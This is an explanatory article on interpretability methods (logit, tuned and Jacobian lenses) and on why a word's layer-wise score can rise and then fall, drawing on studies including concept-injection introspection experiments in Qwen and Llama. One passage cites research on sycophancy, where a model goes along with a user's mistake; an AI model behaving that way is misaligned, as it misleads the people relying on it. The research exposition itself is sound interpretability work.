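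If a reversal still appears under the tuned lens, then the lens could not have predicted it from ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues found such reversals when prompts contained false examples. A reversal of this kind is therefore not a correction that later layers make routinely, but it doesn't establish that anything in the model opposes the word. The lens reads only one token position, and a late attention head may bring in new information from another. The prompt may also produce states so unlike those from the training text that the lens's learned map no longer fits them.

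Poor fit is a concern in *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of three models that accept both images and text. The researchers asked the models whether a given object was in a picture and used a tuned lens to track the probability of "yes" across layers. When they added noise to the picture, that probability often stayed high in the middle layers and dropped towards the end. The predicted answer also switched between "yes" and "no" more often from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that noise prolongs the model's deliberation. But they had trained their lenses on text alone, so the states produced by pictures, especially noisy ones, may have been unlike anything in the training data. The switching could be partly an error in the lens.

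### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a model uses to reach an answer, even if they never appear in its output. A lens that predicts the model's final output is poorly suited to this, so they measured what a hidden state causes later in the network instead of what usually follows it.

The measurement uses derivatives. If raising one number in the middle state by 0.01 raises a number in the final state by 0.03, the derivative is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such derivatives, one for every pair of numbers in the two states. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For each token position t, they measured the effect on the final state at that position and at every later position t′, and then averaged everything into one matrix per layer:

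Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at layer l = Norm(Jₗhₗ) × U

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, effects were measured on the second-to-last layer rather than the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on the prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the "spider" feature makes the model more likely to write "8". Across thousands of unrelated contexts, its most consistent effect is presumably to make the model more likely to write "spider". By averaging, the Jacobian lens keeps this general effect and loses most of the prompt-specific one. Its top words are the ones the state would make the model more likely to write in a typical context, immediately or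 later.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently compute 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. They applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". It showed "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the rest of the word.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was the top word from layers 22 to 24, and words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replaced it at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

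"Nine" and "spiders" were steps towards an answer, and both rose and then lost their lead on prompts that gave the model no reason to suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues also report that in the last few layers, the lens's output generally shifts from unspoken concepts to the next token. A late drop is therefore normal for this lens whenever the concept isn't the word the model is about to write.

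The Jacobian lens can also hide a reversal. In the example with +4 and −6, suppose the later layers respond to the feature itself, in proportion to its strength. Raising the feature by one unit then adds 4 to "yes" directly and subtracts 6 through the later layers, so the derivative is −2. If we ignore effects on later positions, the Jacobian lens gives the same reading as the tuned lens. But if the −6 comes from a different token that nearly always accompanies the feature, changing the feature alone doesn't change the −6, so the Jacobian lens reads +4. The tuned lens still reads −2 because it has only learned what usually happens in the later layers.

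### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming poems and text with typos. Each prompt required the model to work out an intermediate concept that the researchers knew but that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They scored each lens on how often it ranked that concept near the top at any layer.

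The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two, including the multi-step questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on two sets. In both, the researchers read the state at a token where the next word gave no clue to the concept, such as the end of a line of poetry.

For example, on one multi-step question, the Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red", the answer. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" lower on its list.

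The prompts favour the Jacobian lens because the researchers made sure that the concept isn't the output, so a lens that predicts the output will do badly. That is fair if the aim is to find intermediate steps. But the score counts a concept as found if it ranks high at any one layer, so it doesn't test whether the rest of the curve is right. For example, a lens could find "Mars" at the correct layer but show it fading too early.

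The interventions are better evidence. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the state, and the interventions test whether the model uses those directions. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the state's values along two directions. In one of their examples, described in *J-Space*, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

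Swapping one country for another gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping numbers worked in none of 48. The new answer often moved up the model's ranking without reaching the top, so the direction may have been right but the swap too weak. Still, plausible readings such as "nine" and "seven" don't guarantee that researchers can control the model's arithmetic through the same directions.

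Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens has trouble with words of several tokens. For "photosynthesis" it could show only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens, which averages the model's states across many different passages, taken just before a word would appear. It handled long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens it sometimes showed the answer too early.

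### Replications on open models

The forum post that compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 was an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens, and its author concluded that the attempt had failed. The main measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top prediction for the next token, over 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its typical rank was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two ranks were 220 and 221.

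This measure isn't a fair test of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-token predictions worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network, while the tuned lens matched them best at every depth. They regard the mismatch as a feature, since the lens is meant to show concepts that the model is not about to write. In the web-spinning example, "spiders" is a good reading, but this measure would count it as a failure if the next token were "eight".

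The post's second measure, how much probability each lens gave to the words one to five tokens ahead, was closer to what the lens is for. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance by 8 to 9 nats, so it typically gave the right word thousands of times less probability. The reported gaps for GPT-2 medium were smaller at every distance, at 5 to 7.3 nats, although the author concluded that the gap widened in the larger model.

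Even this test has problems. Many upcoming words are commas or words like "the", which no intermediate concept would predict. And a concept that the model could mention may not appear in the next five tokens. Prompts with known intermediate steps, like those Gurnee and colleagues used, would make a fairer test, though GPT-2 may be too weak to work through many of them.

The GPT-2 result raises questions about how reliably researchers can fit the lens, since a method that works on one model may need changes on another. The GPT-2 experiment used only 30 passages and later 150, but Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 were enough to beat the other lenses on Claude. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the average rank in GPT-2's early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, while leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference in Claude.

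*JLence*, a reproduction on GitHub, had more success with four open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers and found it only around layer 22.

This difference is impressive, but "Paris" is the final answer, not an intermediate step, and Gurnee and colleagues criticise the tuned lens for reading the answer early. The better evidence is that "France", which appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output, ranked first at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

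*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's next token. In the middle of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens or better. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. A pattern in which the Jacobian lens improves with size fits these results and those from GPT-2 small and medium, which are smaller than either Qwen, but not Claude, where the logit lens was again the better predictor through most of the network.

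The directions may also be less specific than their labels suggest. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answer for the capital of France from Paris to Beijing, but it also changed the answer for Germany to Beijing, with a probability of 72 per cent. The "France" direction in this model seems to stand for something closer to "European country". In Qwen2.5-7B, the same edit barely changed the answer for Germany. In some models, a curve labelled "France" might therefore rise in response to other European countries.

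### How much information a curve keeps

All three lenses reduce thousands of numbers to a score for each word, and researchers usually plot the scores for only one or two words. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much information remains in those few scores. They showed models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" Then they trained probes to recover properties of the scene from three sources: the full residual stream, the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and the model's final scores for those two words.

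For Qwen3-VL-8B, linear probes gave these results:

| What the probe receives | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Full residual stream at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| "Yes" and "no" at the output | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |

The curves for "yes" and "no" contain much less information than the full state but far more than the final scores. Some of this information should be irrelevant to the answer. The question sometimes named the object's colour but never asked about the number of other objects, yet a probe could still estimate that number from the curves.

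This makes it risky to compare curves from different prompts. If "yes" peaks higher on one set of prompts than on another, the cause might be content that has nothing to do with the answer. Comparing the same prompt with and without a planted concept doesn't fully solve this, because two concepts might produce different "yes" curves for reasons unrelated to whether the model detects them.

A flat curve is also weak evidence that information is absent. Curves for two words weren't enough to recover the colour, but when Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probe separate curves for all the spellings of "yes" and "no", it recovered the colour 84 per cent of the time, almost as well as from the full state.

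This information is also available in the final layer. A probe using only final-layer scores recovered the colour 85 per cent of the time. It used as many scores as the two curves contained, but spread over many more words. For colour, these final-layer scores were more informative than following two words through the whole network.

### Which question each lens answers

The lenses can give different results and all be correct, because they measure different things. The table applies them to three versions of the earlier example. In every version, the feature adds 4 to "yes" in the middle layers and the final logit is −2, but the cause of the −6 change differs.

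| Lens | Question | Later layers always respond to the feature itself | Another token, usually present with the feature, causes the −6 | The −6 occurs only on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What would the model output if the remaining layers added nothing? | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Tuned lens | What output usually follows a state like this on ordinary text? | −2 | −2 | about +4 |
| Jacobian lens | Which words does this state make more likely, now or later, in an average context? | −2 | +4 | about +4 |

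Comparing lenses therefore helps to narrow down the cause of a reversal. If the "yes" reading at layer 60 of Qwen disappeared under a tuned lens, the later layers would probably be making a correction that they also make on ordinary text. That seems unlikely, because ordinary text doesn't involve concepts that researchers have planted in the model's state. In Claude, all three lenses also gave nearly the same readings in the last few layers. If Qwen is similar, changing the lens at layer 60 of 64 would make little difference, and we would have to explain the drop by what the last four layers do.

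## Why a score can rise and then fall

The last four layers of Qwen can lower the probability of "yes" only by adding vectors to the residual stream. An added vector can do this by reducing the logit of "yes", changing the normalisation, or raising the logit of another word. Researchers separate these effects with direct logit attribution, which splits a word's logit into the direct contributions of the model's components.

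### The arithmetic of a falling score

Let cₖ be the direct contribution of layer k to "yes" before normalisation, with c₀ for the initial vector. Let sₗ be the normalisation scale at layer l, meaning the number by which the final normalisation divides the state. Leaving out any constant offset, the logit lens gives

logit of "yes" at layer l = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₗ) / sₗ

Each cₖ is the sum of the contributions from the layer's attention heads and its MLP block. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's contribution by the token its information came from. The terms must add up to the model's actual output no matter how finely they are split. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the same method to models that grade answers, tests this automatically.

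Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 51 words. At layer 40 the contributions to "yes" add up to 6, the scale is 1, and the other 50 words all have logits of 0, so the probability of "yes" is 89 per cent. By layer 60 it is 29 per cent. Any of these changes would produce that fall:

- **Subtraction.** A later component contributes −3 to "yes", and the logit of "yes" falls to 3.
- **A larger scale.** Nothing subtracts from "yes", but later components write large vectors in directions unrelated to any word. The scale doubles, and the logit falls from 6 to 3.
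- **A stronger rival.** "Yes" keeps its logit of 6 while later components raise "no" to 6.86.

| | Layer 40 | Layer 60: subtraction | Layer 60: larger scale | Layer 60: stronger rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions to "yes" | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of "yes" | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "Yes" minus "no" | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.86 |
| "Yes" minus "maybe" | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
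| Probability of "yes" | 89% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The probabilities are the same in all three cases. Researchers can use the logit of "yes" to identify the case with a stronger rival, but not to distinguish subtraction from a larger scale. The difference between two logits can't separate those two cases either, because dividing both logits by 2 also halves their difference. To tell them apart, researchers need the scale itself or the sum before the division.

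A real layer usually changes the sum and the scale together. If the contributions add up to S before the layer, the layer contributes c, and the scale goes from s to s′, then

change in the logit = c/s′ + S × (1/s′ − 1/s)

Here c/s′ is the layer's own contribution, and the rest of the change comes from rescaling what earlier layers wrote. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 6, and a layer adds 1 before scaling but also doubles the scale from 1 to 2. The logit falls to 3.5, because the layer contributes 0.5 and the rescaling subtracts 3. A layer can therefore lower a word's score even when its own contribution is positive.

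Direct logit attribution usually avoids this complication by using the scale from the end of the network for every component, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. This is reasonable for explaining the output, but it changes the shape of the curve. In the larger-scale case, dividing by 2 at every layer gives a flat line at 3. Plotting the curve both ways quickly shows how much of a reversal comes from the scale.

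A larger scale also has limits as an explanation. In Qwen, "no" moved ahead of "yes", and a larger scale couldn't have caused that, because dividing every logit by the same number can reduce a word's lead but can't change the order. And if the whole state doubled in length, the contributions and the scale would both double, so every logit would stay the same. Consistent with this, Haim and McNamee found that changing only the length of a state didn't shift the model's preference between months at any layer. Changing only the direction of the state at the last token did shift it in the late layers.

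### How fast the scale grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the state at each layer in a range of models. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the length grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. The scale grows at the same rate, doubling about every 16 layers. If no later layer reinforces it, a contribution from layer 5 has about a fifth of its original weight by layer 41.

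Some growth is expected, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Every attention and MLP block reads a normalised state, so at the start of training they all write vectors of about the same size, and the total grows as these accumulate. But Heimersheim and Turner found that the later layers of GPT-2 XL also write larger vectors. They guess that the model does this to get rid of old information. To delete a vector exactly, a layer would have to write its negative at the right size, which is hard when the layer receives only the normalised state. Writing new information slightly larger would be easier, and the old information would then fade by comparison.

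If they are right, many concept scores will fall gradually without any component acting on the concept. A sudden drop needs another explanation. Growth of 4.5 per cent per layer lowers a logit of 6 only to 5.74 after one layer, and by about 16 per cent after four. But the growth rate isn't always steady. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's output shrank sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grew again in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs were largest near the end in 11 models. The scale may therefore change fastest where late reversals occur.

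In some of EleutherAI's models, the state became shorter rather than longer at some depths, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner. One of their possible explanations is that these models can predict the scale well enough to cancel old vectors.

### The same information in a new direction

Even if the scale is steady and a late component does subtract from "yes", that component may only be re-encoding the concept in a direction the readout does not measure.

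*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. At layer 6, the logit lens's top prediction was correct 10.8 per cent of the time and the tuned lens's 19.0 per cent. At the last layer, both were correct 39.0 per cent of the time. Part of the gap at layer 6 may come from the constant that the tuned lens adds. The rest suggests that the middle layers held predictions in a form that the unembedding matrix couldn't decode. These figures are averages over many tokens, so they don't establish that re-encoding made any particular concept score fall.

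Researchers can test for re-encoding by training a new probe at every layer. If a probe at layer 60 recovers the concept as well as one at layer 40, the information has survived. But a probe might also recover the concept after the model has lowered the logit of "yes", because later layers could still encode that the middle layers favoured it. Removing the component is a better way to distinguish re-encoding from opposition. If the component re-encodes the concept, later layers depend on the new version, so removing it should make the model worse at using the concept. If the component opposes "yes", removing it should raise the logit of "yes" at the output.

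### An intermediate result that gives way to the answer

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed "Poland" as the top word at layer 18. At layer 19 the MLP block changed it to "Warsaw", which stayed on top until the output. In a plot of the two words' ranks, the curves cross. The researchers found the same pattern at a similar relative depth in most of the models they tested, the largest of which had 176 billion parameters.

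Someone who tracked only "Poland" would see a clear reversal. To test what the MLP block did, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector it had added and reused it on unrelated text. They gave the model a prompt that repeated "table mug free China" and stopped just before the model would produce "China", then replaced the output of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries tested, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd place, and came first 21.3 per cent of the time. The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases.

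A component that only suppressed "Poland" would be unlikely to promote "Beijing". The vector seems to turn a country into its capital, and "Poland" drops in rank as a result. Yet the MLP block could easily meet all three conditions for competing circuits: other components raise "Poland", this one lowers it, and without it "Poland" would probably rank higher at the output.

A better test is whether the answer depends on the word whose score fell. If "Poland" is a step towards "Warsaw", removing "Poland" from the state before layer 19 should make the model less likely to answer "Warsaw". If the two words compete, removing "Poland" should have no effect or make "Warsaw" more likely. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) ran a test of this kind on models trained to answer questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of…?" Probes found every intermediate person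 in the state at the last token. Interventions then showed that the answer depended on the early links in the chain in shallower layers and on the later links in deeper ones. The next section discusses what may be a similar case, the English words that some models seem to pass through when they write in another language.

### Information erased after use

A model may also delete information it no longer needs. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at each position and the tokens around it. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Star" and "Wars" dropped quickly in the early layers. This drop was much less abrupt at other kinds of token.

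Each layer had its own probe, so a simple change of direction can't explain the drop. A linear probe would, however, miss information that the model had re-encoded in a non-linear way. Feucht and colleagues also considered whether the drop occurred because the probes had seen too few names in training. A shortage of names should have affected every token of a name, but the drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens.

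Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines the tokens into one representation of the whole name and then discards the individual tokens. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. When they used the drop to look for multi-token names and words in Wikipedia articles, 44.9 per cent of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7B were such names or words, compared with only 5 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

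Feucht and colleagues didn't identify the components that erase the tokens. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, identified components that erase another kind of information in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. Like Elhage and colleagues, they call the process memory management. One component, the writer, adds information to the stream, and a later one, the eraser, adds the negative of that information.

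The writer in their example is an attention head in layer 0, the first layer. Its output stayed in the stream almost unchanged through layer 1, but only 12 per cent was left after the attention heads in layer 2 had run. Six of the eight heads in that layer had written vectors in the opposite direction, which together cancelled about 91 per cent of the original output. When Janiak and colleagues removed the writer's output from the input to those six heads but left it in the stream, 91 per cent of it remained after layer 2, so the heads had been responding to that output.

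Direct logit attribution is misleading about both the writer and the erasers. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and part of the preference for "bottom" over "top" was attributed to the head in layer 0. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the text that this head received with 300 unrelated passages, its attributed contribution hardly changed. The head's output happens to point partly along the "bottom" direction whatever the text, so the head wasn't using the sentence about the cupboard.

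The erasing heads then appear to contribute in the opposite direction. On 30 samples of training text, the writer's and erasers' contributions to the difference between the model's top two words had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasers cancelled about 61 per cent of the writer's apparent contribution.

A head's negative direct contribution to a score can therefore be clean-up. Suppose an earlier component writes a vector that happens to add 2 to the score for "bottom", and six later heads erase most of that vector, subtracting 1.8. The score rises and then falls, and attribution lists the six heads as lowering it. Removing them might well raise the score at the output too, even though the vector they erase has nothing to do with where things are in a cupboard.

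Varying the prompt can help distinguish heads that are cleaning up from heads that oppose "bottom". Heads that are cleaning up should subtract about the same amount from "bottom" whether or not it is a plausible next word, while heads that oppose it should subtract more when it is a leading candidate. Hiding the writer's output from the heads is less informative, because a head that opposes "bottom" might also act only when it reads a signal for "bottom". Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking attribution against activation patching.

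They studied one head in a very small model. For larger models, Csordás and colleagues used a cruder measure, the cosine similarity between what a layer writes and the state it writes to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing what is already there, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening it. On ten maths problems, layers throughout most of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tended to erase, and layers in the second half tended to strengthen. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models by the depth at which this measure changes sign.

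If Qwen behaves similarly, general erasure probably does not explain a drop in its last four layers. However, the measure covers the whole state, so a layer could erase one concept while strengthening much else. Csordás and colleagues note that the measure also misses new features that a layer writes while it erases or strengthens old ones.

### Information moved to another token

When an attention head copies information to a later token, the original stays in place. The original may then become a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream's norm grows, or another component may erase it. Either change lowers the score read at the original token.

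Csordás and colleagues tested how late in the network a model still uses the information at a token. They replaced the token's state at one layer with an average state and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, after which replacing any of them had little effect. A concept score at one of these tokens could therefore fall sharply in the second half with little effect on the answer.

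Researchers can test whether information has moved between tokens by measuring the concept's score at every token. If the score falls at one token and rises at a later one, and replacing the first token's state no longer changes the output, the information has probably moved. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that models recall the facts in a multi-step question across both layers and tokens, so a curve for a single token may miss some of the steps.

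The movement of information to later tokens can't explain a fall at the last token of a prompt, because no token follows it. The Qwen drop appears to occur at the last token, since the model produces its "yes" or "no" from the state there.

### Confidence adjusted at the end

The last layers may also lower the leading word's score because earlier layers gave it too much probability. Lad and colleagues tracked the entropy of the logit lens's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. In Pythia models, entropy sometimes rose in the final layers, meaning the predictions became less certain just before the output. *Darkness Visible* reports that after "Abraham", "Lincoln" was the top prediction from the first layer onwards, and the last MLP block slightly reduced the model's confidence in it.

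A model could lower its confidence by subtracting from the leading word or by increasing the scale, which flattens all the probabilities together. Some neurons seem to specialise in adjusting confidence, as a later section describes. If other words with equally high scores fall by a similar amount on ordinary text, the model is probably correcting its confidence in general rather than suppressing that word in particular. Such a correction should leave the leading word in the lead, so it couldn't by itself explain why Qwen's answer became "no".

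### Causes and tests

| Cause of the fall | Example | Result that points to this cause and not to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | Early contributions fade as the state of GPT-2 XL grows | The fall disappears when every layer uses the same scale |
| Stronger rival | "No" rises to 6.86 in the worked example | The word keeps its logit and its lead over a third word |
| Re-encoding | The tuned lens finds predictions that the logit lens misses | A new probe still recovers the concept, and removing the component doesn't restore the word at the output |
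| Intermediate result | "Poland" gives way to "Warsaw" | Removing the earlier word from the state damages the answer |
| Erasure after use | Six heads in GELU-4L clear another head's output | The component subtracts the same amount whether or not the word is a plausible answer |
| Movement to another token | Arithmetic tokens stop mattering halfway through Llama 3.1 8B | The score rises at a later token, and replacing the state at the original token has no effect |
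| Confidence adjustment | "Lincoln" loses a little confidence in the last layer | Other leading words fall by a similar amount, and the order stays the same |

These causes can occur together. For example, a model might copy a concept to a later token and then erase the original.

### What a report of a reversal should include

Most of these tests require interventions, but four simpler items would already rule out several explanations.

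The report should plot logits beside probabilities, because a probability curve alone can't show whether a word's own logit fell or other words' logits rose. In another example from *Darkness Visible*, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the MLP block of layer 10, which could mean that "moon" rose, that "planet" fell, or both. Logits alone aren't enough either. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces logits back to the components that produced them, acknowledges that its method misses some suppressive heads because it stops at the logits.

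It should also include at least one logit difference, preferably the word against its main rival and against a third word.

The scale at each layer is the easiest item to record, since it is a single number that the lens already computes, and it can change how a result looks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared logit lens readings for sycophantic cases, in which a model goes along with a user's mistake, and non-sycophantic ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two peaked at 73 per cent of the network's depth, where it was 127 per cent larger than at the output. The researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times to check that the gap was larger than chance would produce, but shuffling can't rule out an effect of the scale. If the scale grew by a factor of 2.27 between the peak and the last layer, that alone could produce the whole fall.

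Finally, the report should show the same curve for a control prompt, one that resembles the original but lacks the feature under study. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) give a good example in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They tested whether LLaMA-2 internally recalls Stevie Wonder when it processes "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". They compared his logit lens score on this prompt with his score on two kinds of altered prompt, one with a different song, such as "Thriller", and one with a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the song title alone caused a high score, the score would stay high when the relation changed.

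In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original prompt gave the higher score in at most 71 per cent of comparisons when Yang and colleagues changed the song, and at most 63 per cent when they changed the relation. Chance would give 50 per cent. Because the differences are this unreliable on single prompts, many pairs of prompts are needed to establish a reversal.

As a control, Rana ran Qwen2.5-7B without telling it to avoid the forbidden word. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose almost identically on prompts where the model later obeyed and on prompts where it later disobeyed. The probability fell after layer 25 only when the instruction was present, so a general bias in the lens or a routine drop in confidence is unlikely to be the cause. The control doesn't show whether the last layers lowered the forbidden word's score or raised a different word's.

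## Evidence from word predictions read at each layer

Rana's control compared prompts that differed by one instruction, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared runs on identical text in which only the activations stored inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct differed. Their study gives good evidence about why the reading for "yes" rises but much weaker evidence about why it falls.

### Concepts injected into an earlier turn

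The researchers first computed a vector for each of nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming, by comparing the model's states on requests to talk about the concept with its states on requests to talk about anything.

The experiment relies on the KV cache, where each of a transformer's attention heads stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. Later tokens can get information about earlier ones only through these vectors. The researchers added a concept vector to the residual stream at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then stopped adding it and sent a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

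The model can't infer the injection from odd things it has written, because the reply is fixed. Nothing disturbs its states while it reads the question either, so any effect of the injection must come through the stored vectors.

The uninjected runs also matter because the plainest prompt gives the model a reason to answer "yes" even when there is no injection. Although the prompt says that the researcher injects thoughts on half of the trials, it also says that a concept "has been injected" into this message and the next.

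With the logit lens, the signal appeared at about layer 48. The gap between the injected and uninjected runs was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the injected reading came close to 100 per cent, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. At the output, the probability of "yes" with the plainest prompt was 0.3 per cent with an injection and 0.2 per cent without. When the prompt included a document that argued that models can introspect, explained the KV cache and quoted an earlier study, the probability was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without.

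The signal appears several layers after the injection, which is unsurprising because *Detecting the Disturbance* found that a model needs many layers to turn a disturbance into an answer. In that paper, a disturbance injected at layer 20 came too late to affect the model's prediction.

The output figures also make it unlikely that the drop occurs because the last layers subtract the same amount from the logit of "yes" on every text. A fixed subtraction would divide the odds of "yes" by the same factor with and without an injection, so the ratio between the two odds would stay the same. If the reading at layer 60 is 99 per cent with an injection and 50 per cent without one, the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of 99. At the output, the ratio for the plainest prompt is only about 1.5. A larger normalisation scale would reduce the ratio, but the scale would have to grow about elevenfold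 in a few layers to reduce it from 99 to 1.5.

This calculation is rough because the layer-60 figures are invented and the output figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. But it suggests that the last layers respond differently to injected and uninjected states, and that this removes most of the difference between them. With the explanatory document, the ratio at the output is about 80, which means that much more of the difference remains.

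### A second curve, for which concept it was

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model's state contained information about which concept had been injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, asked it to answer with a number, and used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit at every layer. They repeated each trial with five different orderings of the list. Because the answer was a digit, a tendency to write words related to the concept couldn't have produced the right choice.

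The researchers measured the result in bits of mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reveals about the concept they injected. With nine equally likely concepts, this ranges from 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing to 3.17 bits if it always identifies the concept. The plainest prompt gave 0.61 bits, the explanatory document raised this to 1.05, and the best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66.

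Accuracy varied greatly between concepts. With the explanatory document, the readings at layer 62 included these:

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average probability over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" and "truth" together received three quarters of the probability on average, so their high scores partly reflect a general preference for those answers. "Love" scored lower, but when the researchers injected it, its probability was eight times its average, which is better evidence that the state contained that concept.

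The mutual information peaked at layers 61 and 62 and fell in the last two layers, much like the reading for "yes". This second drop is harder to explain by a competing answer becoming stronger. Before computing the mutual information, the researchers removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the other nine probabilities to total 100 per cent, so a late rise in "no injection" would not have affected the measure. The scores of the nine concepts must have changed relative to one another. Some component may have erased information about the concept, or the last layers may have flattened the probabilities or added a preference for particular digits.

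### Control questions and larger models

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with questions unrelated to injection. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on four questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, this change was larger than the one on the question about injected thoughts.

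The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, the random vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, while the concept vectors raised it by 21.1. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and not only on its length.

All of these comparisons concern only the output, so they don't establish that the rise in the middle layers is specific to questions about injection. An injection could also raise "yes" at layer 60 on other questions, with the last layers correcting it each time.

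The study also tested two larger models on concept identification and on the question about injected thoughts, with the results below. Accuracy is the average of how often the model answers "yes" with an injection and how often it answers "no" without one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Layers | Layers injected | Peak layer for identifying the concept | Accuracy, plainest prompt | Accuracy, with document |
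|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 21–42 | 61–62 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 26–53 | 78 | 75.2% | 37.9% |
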